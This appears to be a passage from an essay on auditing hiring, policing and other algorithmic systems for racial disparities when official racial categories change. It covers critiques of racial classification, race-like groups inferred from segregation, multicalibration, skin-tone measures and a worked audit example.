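Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. A basic price index follows the cost of a fixed basket of goods:

price index = cost of the basket at today's prices ÷ cost at the starting prices × 100

Suppose a household buys 100 loaves at $2 and 20 film rentals at $5, for a total of $300. A year later bread costs $2.20 and rentals still cost $5, so the same basket costs $320 and the index is 106.7. Because the quantities have not changed, the increase must come from prices.

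The household may meanwhile have given up film rentals for a streaming service. If the price of streaming then doubles, the index will not show the increase, just as a fairness audit will not show how a group is treated if the form has no box for it. Economists still think inflation can be measured. Statistical agencies revise the basket and price the old and new versions side by side for a time so that they can join the two series. The third premise would rule out price indexes along with fairness audits, which is a good reason to reject it in its original form.

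In some respects, the comparison makes audits look more consistent than they are. A basket fixes the contents, while a list of races fixes only the labels. A year later, the index still covers 100 loaves, but the "Hispanic" row may contain a different mixture of people. To hold the contents constant, an auditor would have to follow the same applicants over time or send a chatbot the same list of names every year. Even then, people might begin to associate those names with different races.

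Unlike the bread in the basket, people can also react to being categorised. When they see a new box on a form, they may start to use its name for themselves, organise under it or object to it. Hanna and colleagues call this sort of process "making up people", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Ian Hacking.

Another difference is that statisticians can choose a basket by looking at what households spend, while auditors have no equally neutral record of which races to include. An auditor might try to list every group that employers treat differently, but would need data on those groups to identify them. Someone has to choose the candidate groups first, and that choice is part of the politics that Omi and Winant describe.

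### Classification as a racial project

Hanna and colleagues therefore treat the auditor as a participant in racial politics. They argue that turning race into a variable means classifying people, and that classifying people is itself a racial project in Omi and Winant's sense. Much of their evidence is historical. Francis Galton, a founder of social statistics, was a eugenicist who used his methods to argue that Europeans were superior. Colonial governments needed racial categories to decide whom they could enslave. Hanna and colleagues also quote the political scientist Melissa Nobles, who calls census-taking "one of the institutional mechanisms by which racial boundaries are set".

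A method's origins do not determine whether it is useful now. Civil rights lawyers use statistics that Galton helped to develop, for purposes he would probably have disliked. The argument about the present effects of classification is stronger. If a category helps decide who can bring a claim or receive money, whoever defines it is distributing resources, intentionally or not.

Hanna and colleagues also object to treating race as an attribute of individuals, since they regard it as a relationship that institutions maintain between groups. An engineer can close a gap in a fairness metric by adjusting the system, but the institutions that produced the gap remain unchanged. The researchers criticize this approach for treating everyone alike "from an algorithmic perspective" without acknowledging that society does not.

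They give an example from predictive policing, in which software uses past police records to forecast crime. Rashida Richardson and colleagues studied 13 American jurisdictions with such systems. In nine, the systems had used data from periods when the local police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A city can see that such data are unfit for use without an impact ratio, and an acceptable ratio might have reassured officials who should have been examining the police.

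Hanna and colleagues still want results broken down by race. They distinguish between a group fairness criterion, which requires some measure to be equal across groups, and disaggregated analysis, which describes how the system performs for each group. They object to the belief that meeting the criterion makes a system fair. They also warn against Benthall and Haynes's proposal to replace race with "race-like" groups that an algorithm infers from segregation. They argue that measuring something else would sidestep the problem, and that readers would probably take the new groups for races anyway, as many customers of genetic testing companies do with estimates of ancestry.

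So their critique supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the three-premise argument. An auditor with a fixed list of racial categories can describe a disparity, but not from a neutral standpoint, and the description does not show what caused the disparity or how to repair it.

### Whether race can be a cause

Some auditors want to know whether race caused a decision, so they ask whether it would have been different if the applicant had been White and everything else had stayed the same. Statisticians have long objected to this question on practical grounds, under the slogan "no causation without manipulation," because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment.

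Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, has a deeper objection, which Hanna and colleagues summarise as the charge that such comparisons rest on a "sociologically incoherent conception of what race references". Race affects where people live, which schools they attend and how the police treat them. Comparing a Black man and a White man who were identical in all these respects would therefore leave out much of what it means to be Black in the United States.

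The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about sex in 2020. Causal models usually assume modularity, which means that a researcher can change one part of a system without changing the other causal links. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social status. If that is also true of race, a diagram with an arrow from "race" to "neighbourhood" would misdescribe the relation, because living in a segregated neighbourhood would be part of being Black.

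The dispute affects how an auditor reads a result. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from a richer neighbourhood and 40% from a poorer one, whatever their race. If 80% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants live in the richer neighbourhood, the lender approves 64% of White applicants and 49% of Black applicants. An auditor who compares applicants within each neighbourhood finds no gap, and may conclude that race had no effect on the lender's decisions. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu would answer that, by adjusting for neighbourhood, the auditor has removed part of race from the comparison and then reported that race made no difference.

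*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a similar problem for developers who try to remove racial information from a system's inputs. In the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood, born at Amritsar" was White. The appeals court thus treated caste, ancestry and birthplace as grounds for deciding his race. Developers who treat such facts as mere proxies, and remove them to isolate race itself, also remove what officials used to define race.

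The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offer a reply that defends much of the experimental work. They treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of elements such as name, dialect, skin colour and neighbourhood. A researcher can change one of these elements, though not the whole bundle. When Bertrand and Mullainathan put Jamal instead of Greg on a CV, they measured the effect of a name. Likewise, if an auditor changes a name in a prompt and the chatbot's answer changes, the new name certainly caused the difference, but calling it "the effect of race" requires a further inference.

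Kohler-Hausmann does not think hiring experiments that vary applicants' names isolate an effect of race, but she grants that some of them are evidence of discrimination. In her view, the name matters to an employer only because of what being Black already means in that labour market. An experiment can reveal this meaning, and people can then judge whether acting on it is wrong. The experiment is worth doing whether or not it isolates an effect of race, and the disagreement is over how to describe its result.

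The objection doesn't apply to the impact ratio itself, because the ratio is not a causal claim. It does apply when an auditor adjusts the ratio for education or address, because the auditor must then decide which differences belong to race. Political struggle can change the right decision too. If housing segregation disappeared, address would have much less to do with race, and adjusting for it would remove less of what the auditor wanted to measure.

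### Whether auditing by race reifies it

Another criticism is that auditing by race helps keep race in existence. Benthall and Haynes present this as a dilemma for system designers. If they ignore race, their systems will learn and reproduce the racial inequality in the data, but if they use racial labels to correct that inequality, they reify race by treating a position in a social hierarchy as a property of the person.

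Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle in which people place others in racial categories and sort them into different neighbourhoods and schools. The separated groups then have unequal opportunities and outcomes, which makes the categories seem to describe real kinds of people. Benthall and Haynes think even the civil rights laws of the 1960s "reified the same racial categories" that earlier governments had used for segregation, because officials had to count people by those categories to enforce the laws.

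"Reify" covers two claims here that need different evidence: that racial statistics encourage people to believe race is natural, and that official counting helps turn a collection of people into a group. Medicine provides the clearest examples of the first. Bernstein disagrees with Hanna and colleagues about much else, but both worry about medical researchers who treat administrative categories as biological. Bernstein notes that a drug trial can meet the federal requirement to include African Americans by recruiting only Somali Americans in Minneapolis, whose results may have little bearing on most Black patients. A table of selection rates carries less of this risk, as long as nobody attributes a low rate to an inborn trait of the group.

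Bernstein also makes the second claim. He says that identities such as "Hispanic" and "Asian American" barely existed in 1977, when the government adopted its standard list, and are now mainstream, while "Chicano" and "Italian American", which the list left out, have fallen into disuse. He describes a plausible process in which agencies collect data in the official categories, researchers have little choice but to use the data, and news reports repeat the results. Money can strengthen the effect. The government warned that its categories should not determine who qualified for any programme, but they soon did. In an extreme case from 1995, the Small Business Administration ruled that a Sephardic Jew qualified for a contracting preference as a Hispanic because his ancestors had fled Spain centuries earlier.

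But Bernstein does not measure how much of the change official counting caused. Activists were using "Asian American" in the late 1960s, before the government had a standard list. Immigration from Asia and Latin America has also grown greatly since then, and would have made larger groups more useful to politicians and advertisers whatever categories the forms used. Other cases count against a strong version of the claim. After decades of official forms, many Latinos still did not pick one of the listed races, and Arab Americans organised to demand their own category while the government counted them as White. Officials seem able to strengthen a group identity and spread its name, but they cannot create or abolish one at will.

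Fairness audits probably reinforce racial categories much less, if at all, than school, medical and census forms do. People encounter those forms long before they apply for a job through an audited program, and few applicants will ever read the audit. Nobody appears to have measured the audits' effect. The risk is greater when a company uses an audit to set different rules for each group, because a person's racial label then helps decide how the system treats them.

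### The colour-blind conclusion

Some critics conclude that governments should stop classifying people by race, or do it much less. Bernstein takes the more moderate position that the government should review every use of racial categories and keep only those that serve a "compelling interest", the standard that American courts apply when a government treats people differently by race. He often wants finer groups where the government keeps classifying people. He points out that health differs greatly between Native American reservations within Arizona, and that the FBI sorts hate crimes by 29 kinds of victim instead of copying the federal list.

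Bernstein hopes that official racial categories will eventually become unnecessary, and he cites religion as a precedent. In the 1920s the Ku Klux Klan drew much of its strength from hostility to Catholics, and in 1960 many Protestant Democrats refused to vote for a Catholic for president. By January 2021 the president, the Speaker of the House and six Supreme Court justices were Catholic, and hardly anyone objected. He thinks racial divisions could also fade if the government does not "stand in the way".

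The precedent shows that a bitter division can fade, but not that a lack of official categories made this one fade, or that race would follow the same course. An employer who dislikes Catholics usually has to find out who is Catholic, while many people believe they can see race at a glance.

The federal proposals of 2026 go further than Bernstein did, and only some of the reasons for them concern the nature of race. The EEOC calls the categories on its employer form largely arbitrary, a complaint similar to Bernstein's. The Census Bureau argues from the purpose of the census, calling race "immaterial" to dividing House seats among the states. Contreras also reports the practical reasons that a shorter form might persuade more people to respond and that existing government records could replace some of the questions.

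Race does not affect the number of seats a state receives, but the instability of racial categories does not settle whether the census should serve other purposes. The proposal would also do harm beyond racial statistics. In Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026), senators who oppose it quote the Bureau's own filing, according to which the rule as a whole, which would also exclude many noncitizens, "deteriorates the accuracy" of figures such as poverty and unemployment rates.

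The main reply to the colour-blind position is that disparities can exist without racial labels. As Benthall and Haynes point out, COMPAS did not use race as an input, yet its scores differed by race because other facts about defendants were correlated with race. Journalists found the difference because the sheriff's office had recorded race separately. If the office had stopped recording it, the scores would have been the same, but the journalists could not have compared them by race.

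Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, explains how a disparity can look acceptable once people leave race out of the discussion. She draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who identified several habits of argument that make racial inequality seem reasonable. In one of them, naturalisation, someone might explain segregated neighbourhoods by saying that people prefer to live among others like themselves, leaving out the housing policies that kept Black families away. An auditor who compares neighbours, finds no gap and stops there could make the same mistake. This is a useful warning about one style of reasoning, but it does not refute Bernstein, who discusses slavery and discrimination openly and wants some racial data to be more detailed.

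COMPAS also does not show what happens to inequality in a country that stops counting people by race. Racial gaps might persist unseen, as civil rights organisations fear, or shrink slowly as the categories lost influence, as Bernstein hopes. The two sides largely agree on where the categories came from. Bernstein attributes the federal list to "amateur anthropology and sociology", lobbying and inertia, and Omi had criticised the same definitions as inconsistent almost 30 years earlier. In *Don’t let the Census stop measuring race*, Norton (2026), a public health scientist, also accepts that race has no inherent biological meaning, but concludes that the government must keep counting because the categories are embedded in American society and affect people's health.

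Both sides agree that people made these categories, but that alone doesn't settle whether to keep counting by race. The argument for stopping also depends on the claim that official counting does a good deal to sustain racial divisions, while the argument for continuing depends on the claim that employers, landlords and police will go on acting on race whether or not anyone counts. The second claim has more evidence behind it. Employers who rejected applicants called Lakisha and Jamal did so without an official record of their race, and software can reproduce a racial pattern from data that never mention race.

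One of the two possible mistakes is also easier to discover than the other. If counting does sustain racial divisions, researchers who keep counting can keep looking for the effect and argue for stopping later. If a government stops counting and the disparities persist, it will have lost much of the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Experiments with names could supply some of that evidence without using individuals' racial records. But researchers choose the names from birth records, voter files and census tables that list people by race, so without new records the names would come from an ever older generation.

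## Ways of auditing when categories change

An auditor who still compares racial groups can respond to changing categories by dropping the preset list and deriving groups from the data. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the list and record enough about each label to notice when the list, the people under each label or their treatment changes.

### Groups drawn from patterns of segregation

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes propose forming groups from who lives apart from whom. They think segregation keeps racial categories going, so a fair system should treat segregated people alike, whatever anyone calls them. Sociologists already measure segregation, for example with the dissimilarity index:

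D = ½ × Σ |*w*ᵢ/W − *b*ᵢ/B|

Here *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in neighbourhood *i*, and W and B are the totals for the city. The index is 0 if both groups are spread in the same way and 1 if they never share a neighbourhood. But it needs racial labels to start with, so Benthall and Haynes sketch a method that does without them:

1. Describe each person by yes-or-no facts about appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), class and national origin.
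2. Add up these facts for each neighbourhood, and scale the totals so that large and small neighbourhoods are comparable.
3. Find the combination of facts that varies most between neighbourhoods, which statisticians call the first principal component.
4. Score each person on that combination and divide people into groups at a cut-off.
5. Use these groups in the fairness metric in place of racial labels.

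An invented town with four neighbourhoods of equal size shows what the method does.

| Neighbourhood | Darker skin | Low income | Foreign-born parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| East | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| South | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| West | 10% | 20% | 15% |

The first principal component is 0.83 × darker skin + 0.55 × low income, and it accounts for 98% of the variation between neighbourhoods. Having foreign-born parents gets no weight because equal numbers of people with foreign-born parents live in each neighbourhood. Scores are 1.39 for a poor person with darker skin, 0.83 for a better-off person with darker skin, 0.55 for a poor person with lighter skin, and 0 for anyone else.

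The cut-off then determines the groups, and Benthall and Haynes do not say where to put it. At 0.7, everyone with darker skin falls into one group, while a cut-off of 1 limits that group to those who are also poor.

If the children of immigrants later became concentrated in one neighbourhood, parentage would gain weight, and the auditor could find the new group before any form had a box for it. The method can therefore detect changes that would otherwise require a new list of categories. Changes in a category's membership do not affect it, because nobody has to state a race. It would miss a change in a category's meaning that left housing patterns the same, such as new prejudice among employers against a group whose members live all over town. If the auditor redraws the groups every year, the results for different years describe different sets of people.

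The data are also a serious cost. To avoid asking for one racial label, the auditor needs every person's appearance, class, origin and address.

Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version for social networks, which looks for the combination of facts that varies most between pairs of connected people. The auditor can then use the assortativity coefficient, *r*, to measure how segregated the resulting groups are. It compares the share of ties that fall within groups with the share expected by chance. With two groups of equal size, chance would put 50% of ties within groups, so if the actual share is 80%, *r* = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

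### What later researchers tested

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested either version when they published. They suggested also collecting racial labels and checking how well the inferred groups match them. If the groups didn't match, critics could say that the method fails to address racial inequality. But they would also welcome a mismatch, because it might reveal a form of discrimination not yet recognised politically. An auditor would need further evidence, such as a low selection rate for the inferred group, to tell whether the method had found such discrimination or had failed.

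No published study appears to have run this test. The closest work to the network version is *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Do and colleagues, 2023), which doesn't use groups. It uses a network to estimate how similar any two people are, then replaces each person's outcome with an average of everyone's outcomes, weighted toward similar people.

Suppose four applicants form two pairs of friends. Each person's average gives a weight of 0.4 to each member of their own pair, including themselves, and 0.1 to each of the other two. If an employer selects both members of one pair, their averages are 0.8 and the other pair's are 0.2, so the measure shows inequality. If the employer selects one person from each pair, all four averages are 0.5 and the measure shows none.

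Liu and colleagues tested their method on links between 1,222 political blogs, giving favourable outcomes only to blogs on one side. Without using the blogs' politics, the method spread the outcomes more evenly and reduced inequality between liberal and conservative blogs from 0.85 to 0.04 on their index. It had to change 32% of the outcomes to do this. The method also reduced inequality between departments in an email network and between countries on a music service.

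The method failed on a second music service, where the researchers wanted men and women to be treated equally. Users there had few connections, and those were almost unrelated to gender (*r* = 0.02, against 0.81 for politics among the blogs). Liu and colleagues did not test race, but they cite research that race and ethnicity are among the strongest influences on who knows whom. The method might therefore work well in a segregated network, though hiring auditors rarely have data on applicants' friendships.

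Another method forms groups from behaviour but still depends on the official categories. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited a model that predicts where people will go next, using phone data from 4.9 million users in Texas. To choose extra training data fairly, they sorted users into clusters by their movements. But they fixed the number of clusters at four and made the cluster sizes match the census shares of Hispanic, White, Black and Asian Texans. The method therefore could not identify a fifth group, however differently its members moved or however poorly the model predicted their movements.

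*One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial labels in image datasets, argues that anyone who measures fairness in practice has to refer to groups that exist in the real world, however loosely. This is a general problem for methods without named groups, because an inequality score alone does not tell a regulator whom a system has harmed.

### Three objections to race-like groups

Hanna and colleagues accept much of Benthall and Haynes's criticism of racial statistics and approve of their focus on a specific inequality, but they reject the remedy. They object that race already affects how people sort each other, so replacing it with something similar evades the problem. The example of the invented town supports their objection, because a cut-off of 1 puts a well-off Black applicant in the same group as White applicants, although a recruiter who avoids Black applicants would reject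 them whether they were rich or poor. This is a strong reason not to replace racial labels, but an auditor could still use the inferred groups alongside them.

Hanna and colleagues also object that race works differently in different institutions, so groups based on housing may make little sense in an audit of courts, schools or employers. They describe the proposal as limited to spatial segregation, overlooking its network version. An auditor using that version would still have to show that the chosen network matters for the decision.

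Their remaining objection is that people will read race-like groups as races whatever the auditor calls them. If so, the method would still reify race, which Benthall and Haynes wanted to avoid. An auditor could reduce the risk by describing a group by the facts that define it, such as "low-income applicants with darker skin", but a short label in a table of results would probably bring the problem back.

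### Measuring appearance

An auditor of face analysis can measure appearance directly and leave race out. *Gender Shades* measured skin type and found that commercial systems performed worst on women with darker skin. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) reviews the scales and image sets that researchers now use. The Fitzpatrick scale has six skin types, and the newer Monk scale has ten. One popular set of celebrity photographs labels skin only as "pale" or "not pale".

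A skin-tone scale with more shades gives more detail, but annotators still have to judge which shade fits. Shilova and colleagues cite evidence that these ratings vary with the annotators' region and culture, and with the race they take the person in the picture to be. If so, perceptions of race affect the data even though annotators are asked only about skin, and the ratings can change as those perceptions change.

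A camera or a skin sensor can replace the annotator. One common measure, the individual typology angle, combines lightness (L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) with the balance of yellow and blue (b*):

angle = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*)

Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an angle of 53°. If dim light lowers L* to 60 in a photograph of the same person, the angle falls to 34°. Calculating the angle from pixels removes the annotator's bias but adds errors from lighting. Shilova and colleagues instead used a program trained to approximate readings from a measuring device. The program is proprietary, so other auditors cannot readily check it.

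Their main proposal is to let the disparity determine where one group ends and the next begins. For two groups, the method looks for the division that maximises

*s* × (1 − *s*) × gap²

where *s* is one group's share of the people and the gap is the difference between their rates of favourable outcomes. The first part of the formula stops the method from picking out a tiny group with an extreme result.

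Suppose a system approves 60%, 60%, 58% and 30% of people in four equal bands from lightest to darkest. Dividing the scale in the middle gives a gap of 16 points (60% against 44%) and a score of 0.0064. Separating only the darkest band gives a gap of 29 points and a score of 0.0161, so the method uses that division. A preset split into "lighter" and "darker" would have hidden how much of the disadvantage fell on one band.

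Shilova and colleagues report that their groups revealed more detailed patterns than earlier divisions had in two sets of face photographs, and that each model's patterns were similar in both sets. An auditor who copies the method should choose the division using some of the people and measure the gap on others, because searching for the largest gap and measuring it on the same people will exaggerate it.

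Physical measurements, such as skin tone, are unaffected when people change how they identify or when officials rename a category. Auditors can also use them to detect harsher treatment of people with darker skin. But these measurements cannot show how a system treats people because of a name, accent or religion, and two people with the same skin tone may belong to groups that employers treat very differently. They are of little use for auditing software that reads only CVs.

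### Searching for badly served subgroups

An auditor can search all the available data for groups that a system serves badly, instead of choosing a physical trait. In *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) call for research that moves beyond racial categories. They consider these categories too American for places such as Europe, where such categories are uncommon.

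An audit that uses a preset list can miss a disparity even when the list contains the right races. Suppose a tool screens 100 people in each of four groups and selects 20 Black men, 80 Black women, 80 White men and 20 White women. The selection rate is 50% for both races and both sexes, but only 20% for Black men and for White women. Computer scientists call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

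Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, guards against this for systems that predict an outcome. Ordinary calibration checks only the listed groups, while multicalibration covers every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from the data, except very small ones. In each subgroup, for example, about 70% of the people given a score of 70% must have the outcome. A program looks for a subgroup whose scores don't match its outcomes, corrects the scores, and repeats until it finds no more. A looser version, multiaccuracy, requires only that predictions be right on average in each subgroup.

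An auditor can run the search without correcting anything. For example, among applicants who scored 70%, the auditor might find that 85% of those who speak Arabic and live in two particular postcodes later did well in the job. The tool would be underrating them, and the auditor would not need a "Middle Eastern" category to discover this. Repeating the search every year could also show that a group's treatment had worsened.

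But the search can find only groups that the data describe. If the file contains nothing related to origin, no program can find a group defined by it. Checking calibration also requires outcomes, which employers rarely have for people they reject. Comparing selection rates doesn't require outcomes, but a search based on them would flag many groups that are rejected for good reason, such as applicants for nursing jobs who have no nursing licence.

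Chance produces false alarms too. Ten yes-or-no facts define 20 groups with one condition and 180 with two. If the tool treats all 200 groups alike, testing each one at the usual 5% level will flag about ten. An auditor can look for suspicious groups among half of the applicants and test those groups on the other half, though this makes the sample smaller.

A more selective approach examines social conditions that the auditor chooses in advance. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that comparisons by race alone hide differences between places. Its census experiment constrained income-prediction models to make favourable predictions at similar rates across races. Racial disparities grew when the results were divided by neighbourhood deprivation. Adding deprivation to the models' inputs did not reliably help and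 sometimes widened the overall racial gap. This approach can show how the conditions attached to a racial category vary, but it still depends on racial labels and on the auditor's choice of conditions.

### Regrouping words by frequency

Audits of language models use lists of words as well as lists of people, and a program can regroup those too. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, a paper on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps, collected terms for social groups from older tests and word lists. They then discarded the original groupings and built new ones:

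1. Put all the terms for one subject, such as race or age, into a single pool.
2. Keep only terms that the model stores as a single unit and that rarely form the start of a longer word.
3. Separate the terms by part of speech.
4. Sort each set by how often the terms appear in a large sample of web text, and start a new group when a term is less than a third as common as the first term in the current group.
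5. Merge a leftover term with a neighbouring group of similar frequency, or drop it.

Saito and colleagues used the groups to train a model to give words in the same group similar probabilities in ambiguous questions. After a short training run, the model's bias score on those questions fell from 0.123 to 0.024, compared with 0.047 when they used the original groups. A program can also easily rebuild the groups from newer text to reflect changes in how common each word is.

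The method's groups are hard to interpret. One of its racial groups is "American, white, black, European, Chinese", which mixes nationality, colour and continent. A gap between "American" and "black" would be hard to explain because many people are both. A nationality group includes "rich", and the frequencies of "white" and "black" presumably include descriptions of cars and coffee as well as people. Saito and colleagues leave removing such terms by hand to future work, but an auditor would have to do it so that readers could understand the groups.

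The method is also likely to miss the newest categories. "Middle Eastern" fails the single-unit rule because it is two words, and a recently coined name is often too rare to have its own unit. The program would therefore often filter out a change of list or signal before forming any groups. Saito and colleagues did not propose the method as an audit, and they still measured bias with a test that uses preset social categories.

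### Dated labels and several measures of race

Keeping familiar categories avoids this loss of meaning, but the auditor then needs to know where each label came from. In the COMPAS dispute, nobody could say whether deputies or defendants had chosen the racial labels, because the data lacked the few extra columns needed to record this.

| What to record | Applicant who ticks a box | Applicant whose race software infers |
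|---|---|---|
| Category | White | Hispanic 81%, White 13% |
| Category list | 1997 federal standard | Groups in the surname table |
| Who assigned it | The applicant | The auditor's software |
| How | Online form that allows several answers | Surname and address, with the year of each census table |
| When | 12 March 2026 | 2 November 2026 |

The column for inferred race matters because some large companies now use inferred race in their audits. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system in routine use on a technology platform. The system estimates race because many platforms have racial data for few or none of their users. The earlier *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* explains that the designers chose on principle not to place individual members in racial categories. Such an audit has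 no fixed label to put a date on, but auditors can record when the estimate was made and which tables it used.

Dates on racial labels help an auditor recognise when a category's membership or the list of categories has changed. *Data Collection without Definitions* (Darity and Lefebvre, 2024) cites research finding that people with one Black and one White parent changed their survey answers around the time of Barack Obama's election. An auditor who combined labels from 2007 and 2009 without dates could not check for such a shift. Dates are easy to store, but correcting a problem they reveal requires new answers, and nobody can reliably add dates to an old, undated file.

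Collecting more than one measure of race can show which one a decision follows. Suppose recruiters select 152 of 400 applicants who tick "Hispanic", or 38%, and the form also asks what race strangers usually assume they are. Of these applicants, 320 answer "Hispanic" and 80 answer "White". If recruiters select 112 of the first group (35%) and 40 of the second (50%), treatment seems to follow appearance more closely than identity. Repeating both questions in later audits would also show whether people had begun to read the same looks differently. Hanna and colleagues favour this kind of measurement, but it makes the form longer and more intrusive and divides applicants into smaller groups.

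### Names without definitions

The economists Darity and Lefebvre suggest a simpler repair to the federal list, keeping the category names but deleting the official definitions. Most of the definitions refer to a person's "origins" in the "original peoples" of some region. Someone who traced their family back 13 generations, to about 1619, would have 8,192 ancestors to classify. Taken literally, the definitions would also require anyone with known White ancestry to identify as White, a requirement people routinely ignore.

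Darity and Lefebvre know of no major national survey that prints the definitions beside the question, so they expect answers to change little. Comparisons over time would improve slightly, because officials could no longer alter a data series by rewriting a definition. Researchers would have to ask what "Black" or "Asian" meant to people when they answered, which Darity and Lefebvre think good researchers should do anyway.

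The proposal is cheap and removes one artificial source of change, but it does not detect real ones. It also suits old categories better than new ones. Most Americans have a settled idea of "White", but people from Armenia or Afghanistan may not know whether "Middle Eastern or North African" includes them. Printed examples can change answers greatly, as the Census Bureau found when it added "Cajun" to its ancestry question. Under the proposal, agencies could still write their own definitions, so two agencies might count different people under the same name, though the authors expect this to be rare.

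### What finer groups cost

Splitting a broad category can reveal disparities that its average hides, and it prepares an auditor for a change of list, since detailed answers can be recombined later. Smaller groups, however, give less certain results. The usual 95% margin of error for a selection rate is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the selection rate and *n* is the number of applicants. With 30 applicants and a rate of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 30) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

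| Applicants in the group | Margin at a 50% selection rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

The auditor knows exactly how many of those 30 people the tool selected. The margin describes how far their selection rate could be from the tool's overall rate for similar applicants. If the tool really selects half of every group, a group of 30 could easily show a rate anywhere from 32% to 68%. Dividing that rate by a large group's rate of 50% would give an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.36, so a ratio below four-fifths would be weak evidence that the tool treats the groups differently.

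If an audit used 26 groups, as the Boston hospital study did, about one result would fall outside its margin by chance alone. That study had data on 418,000 visits, and few employers could match that sample size.

Combining three years of data would raise the number of applicants from 30 to 90 and reduce the margin of error to 10 points. But this assumes that the tool and the group stayed the same over that time, and an auditor of changing categories wants to find out whether they did. A sensible compromise is to collect detailed answers, publish results for broad groups every year, and report on smaller groups once they include enough people, with the margin of error beside each figure.

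### A hiring audit whose list gains a category

Suppose the federal employer form gains a "Middle Eastern or North African" category, and a company must use it in this year's audit of its hiring tool. Last year's figures come from the invented audit described earlier, in which the Hispanic impact ratio was 0.76. The auditor wants to know how the tool treats each group now and whether the Hispanic ratio has changed.

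For one year, the company asks every applicant both the old race question and the new one, in random order because answering one may influence the other. It stores each answer with its date and the version of the question. The form is slightly longer, but the auditor can calculate the results for the same people under both lists of categories.

| | Last year, old list | This year, old list | This year, new list |
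|---|---|---|---|
| White | 300 of 600 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 282 of 540 (52.2%) |
| Middle Eastern or North African | No category | No category | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Hispanic | 152 of 400 (38%) | 164 of 400 (41%) | 164 of 400 (41%) |
| Hispanic impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Middle Eastern impact ratio | Unknown | Unknown | 0.57 |

The published ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.79. On the old list, which gives a like-for-like comparison, it rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The ratio is lower on the new list because that list takes a group with a low selection rate out of the White category. The same decisions therefore pass the four-fifths test on the old list and fail it on the new one. Even the like-for-like rise is weak evidence that the tool has improved, because a three-point difference between two sets of 400 applicants could easily be chance.

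The Middle Eastern result is more worrying. With 60 applicants, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the ratio could plausibly range from 0.35 to 0.80, assuming the White rate is exact. The auditor should report this result and investigate the tool.

Before looking at results, the auditor also has to decide how to count people who tick several boxes. If 20 of the 60 had also ticked "White" and the auditor moved them to "Two or More Races", only 40 would remain in the new category, and the margin would grow to about 14 points. Publishing the figures both ways would show whether the decision affects the results.

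Next year the company can drop the old question and use only the new list. This year's two ratios link the old results to the new ones, much as statisticians join an old price index to a new one. If next year's Hispanic ratio is again 0.79 on the new list, the auditor can treat it as roughly equal to 0.82 on the old one. The link becomes less reliable as the mix of applicants changes, so the company should ask both questions again every few years.

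The double answers suggest that about a tenth of last year's White applicants would have chosen the new category, but they do not show how many of those people the tool selected. The Middle Eastern series therefore starts this year.

The auditor can also search half of this year's applications for groups that are badly served but have no category yet, then check any finding on the other half. If applicants who list Dari, a language of Afghanistan, have a low selection rate in both halves and their qualifications do not explain it, next year's form could offer "Afghan" as a more detailed answer.
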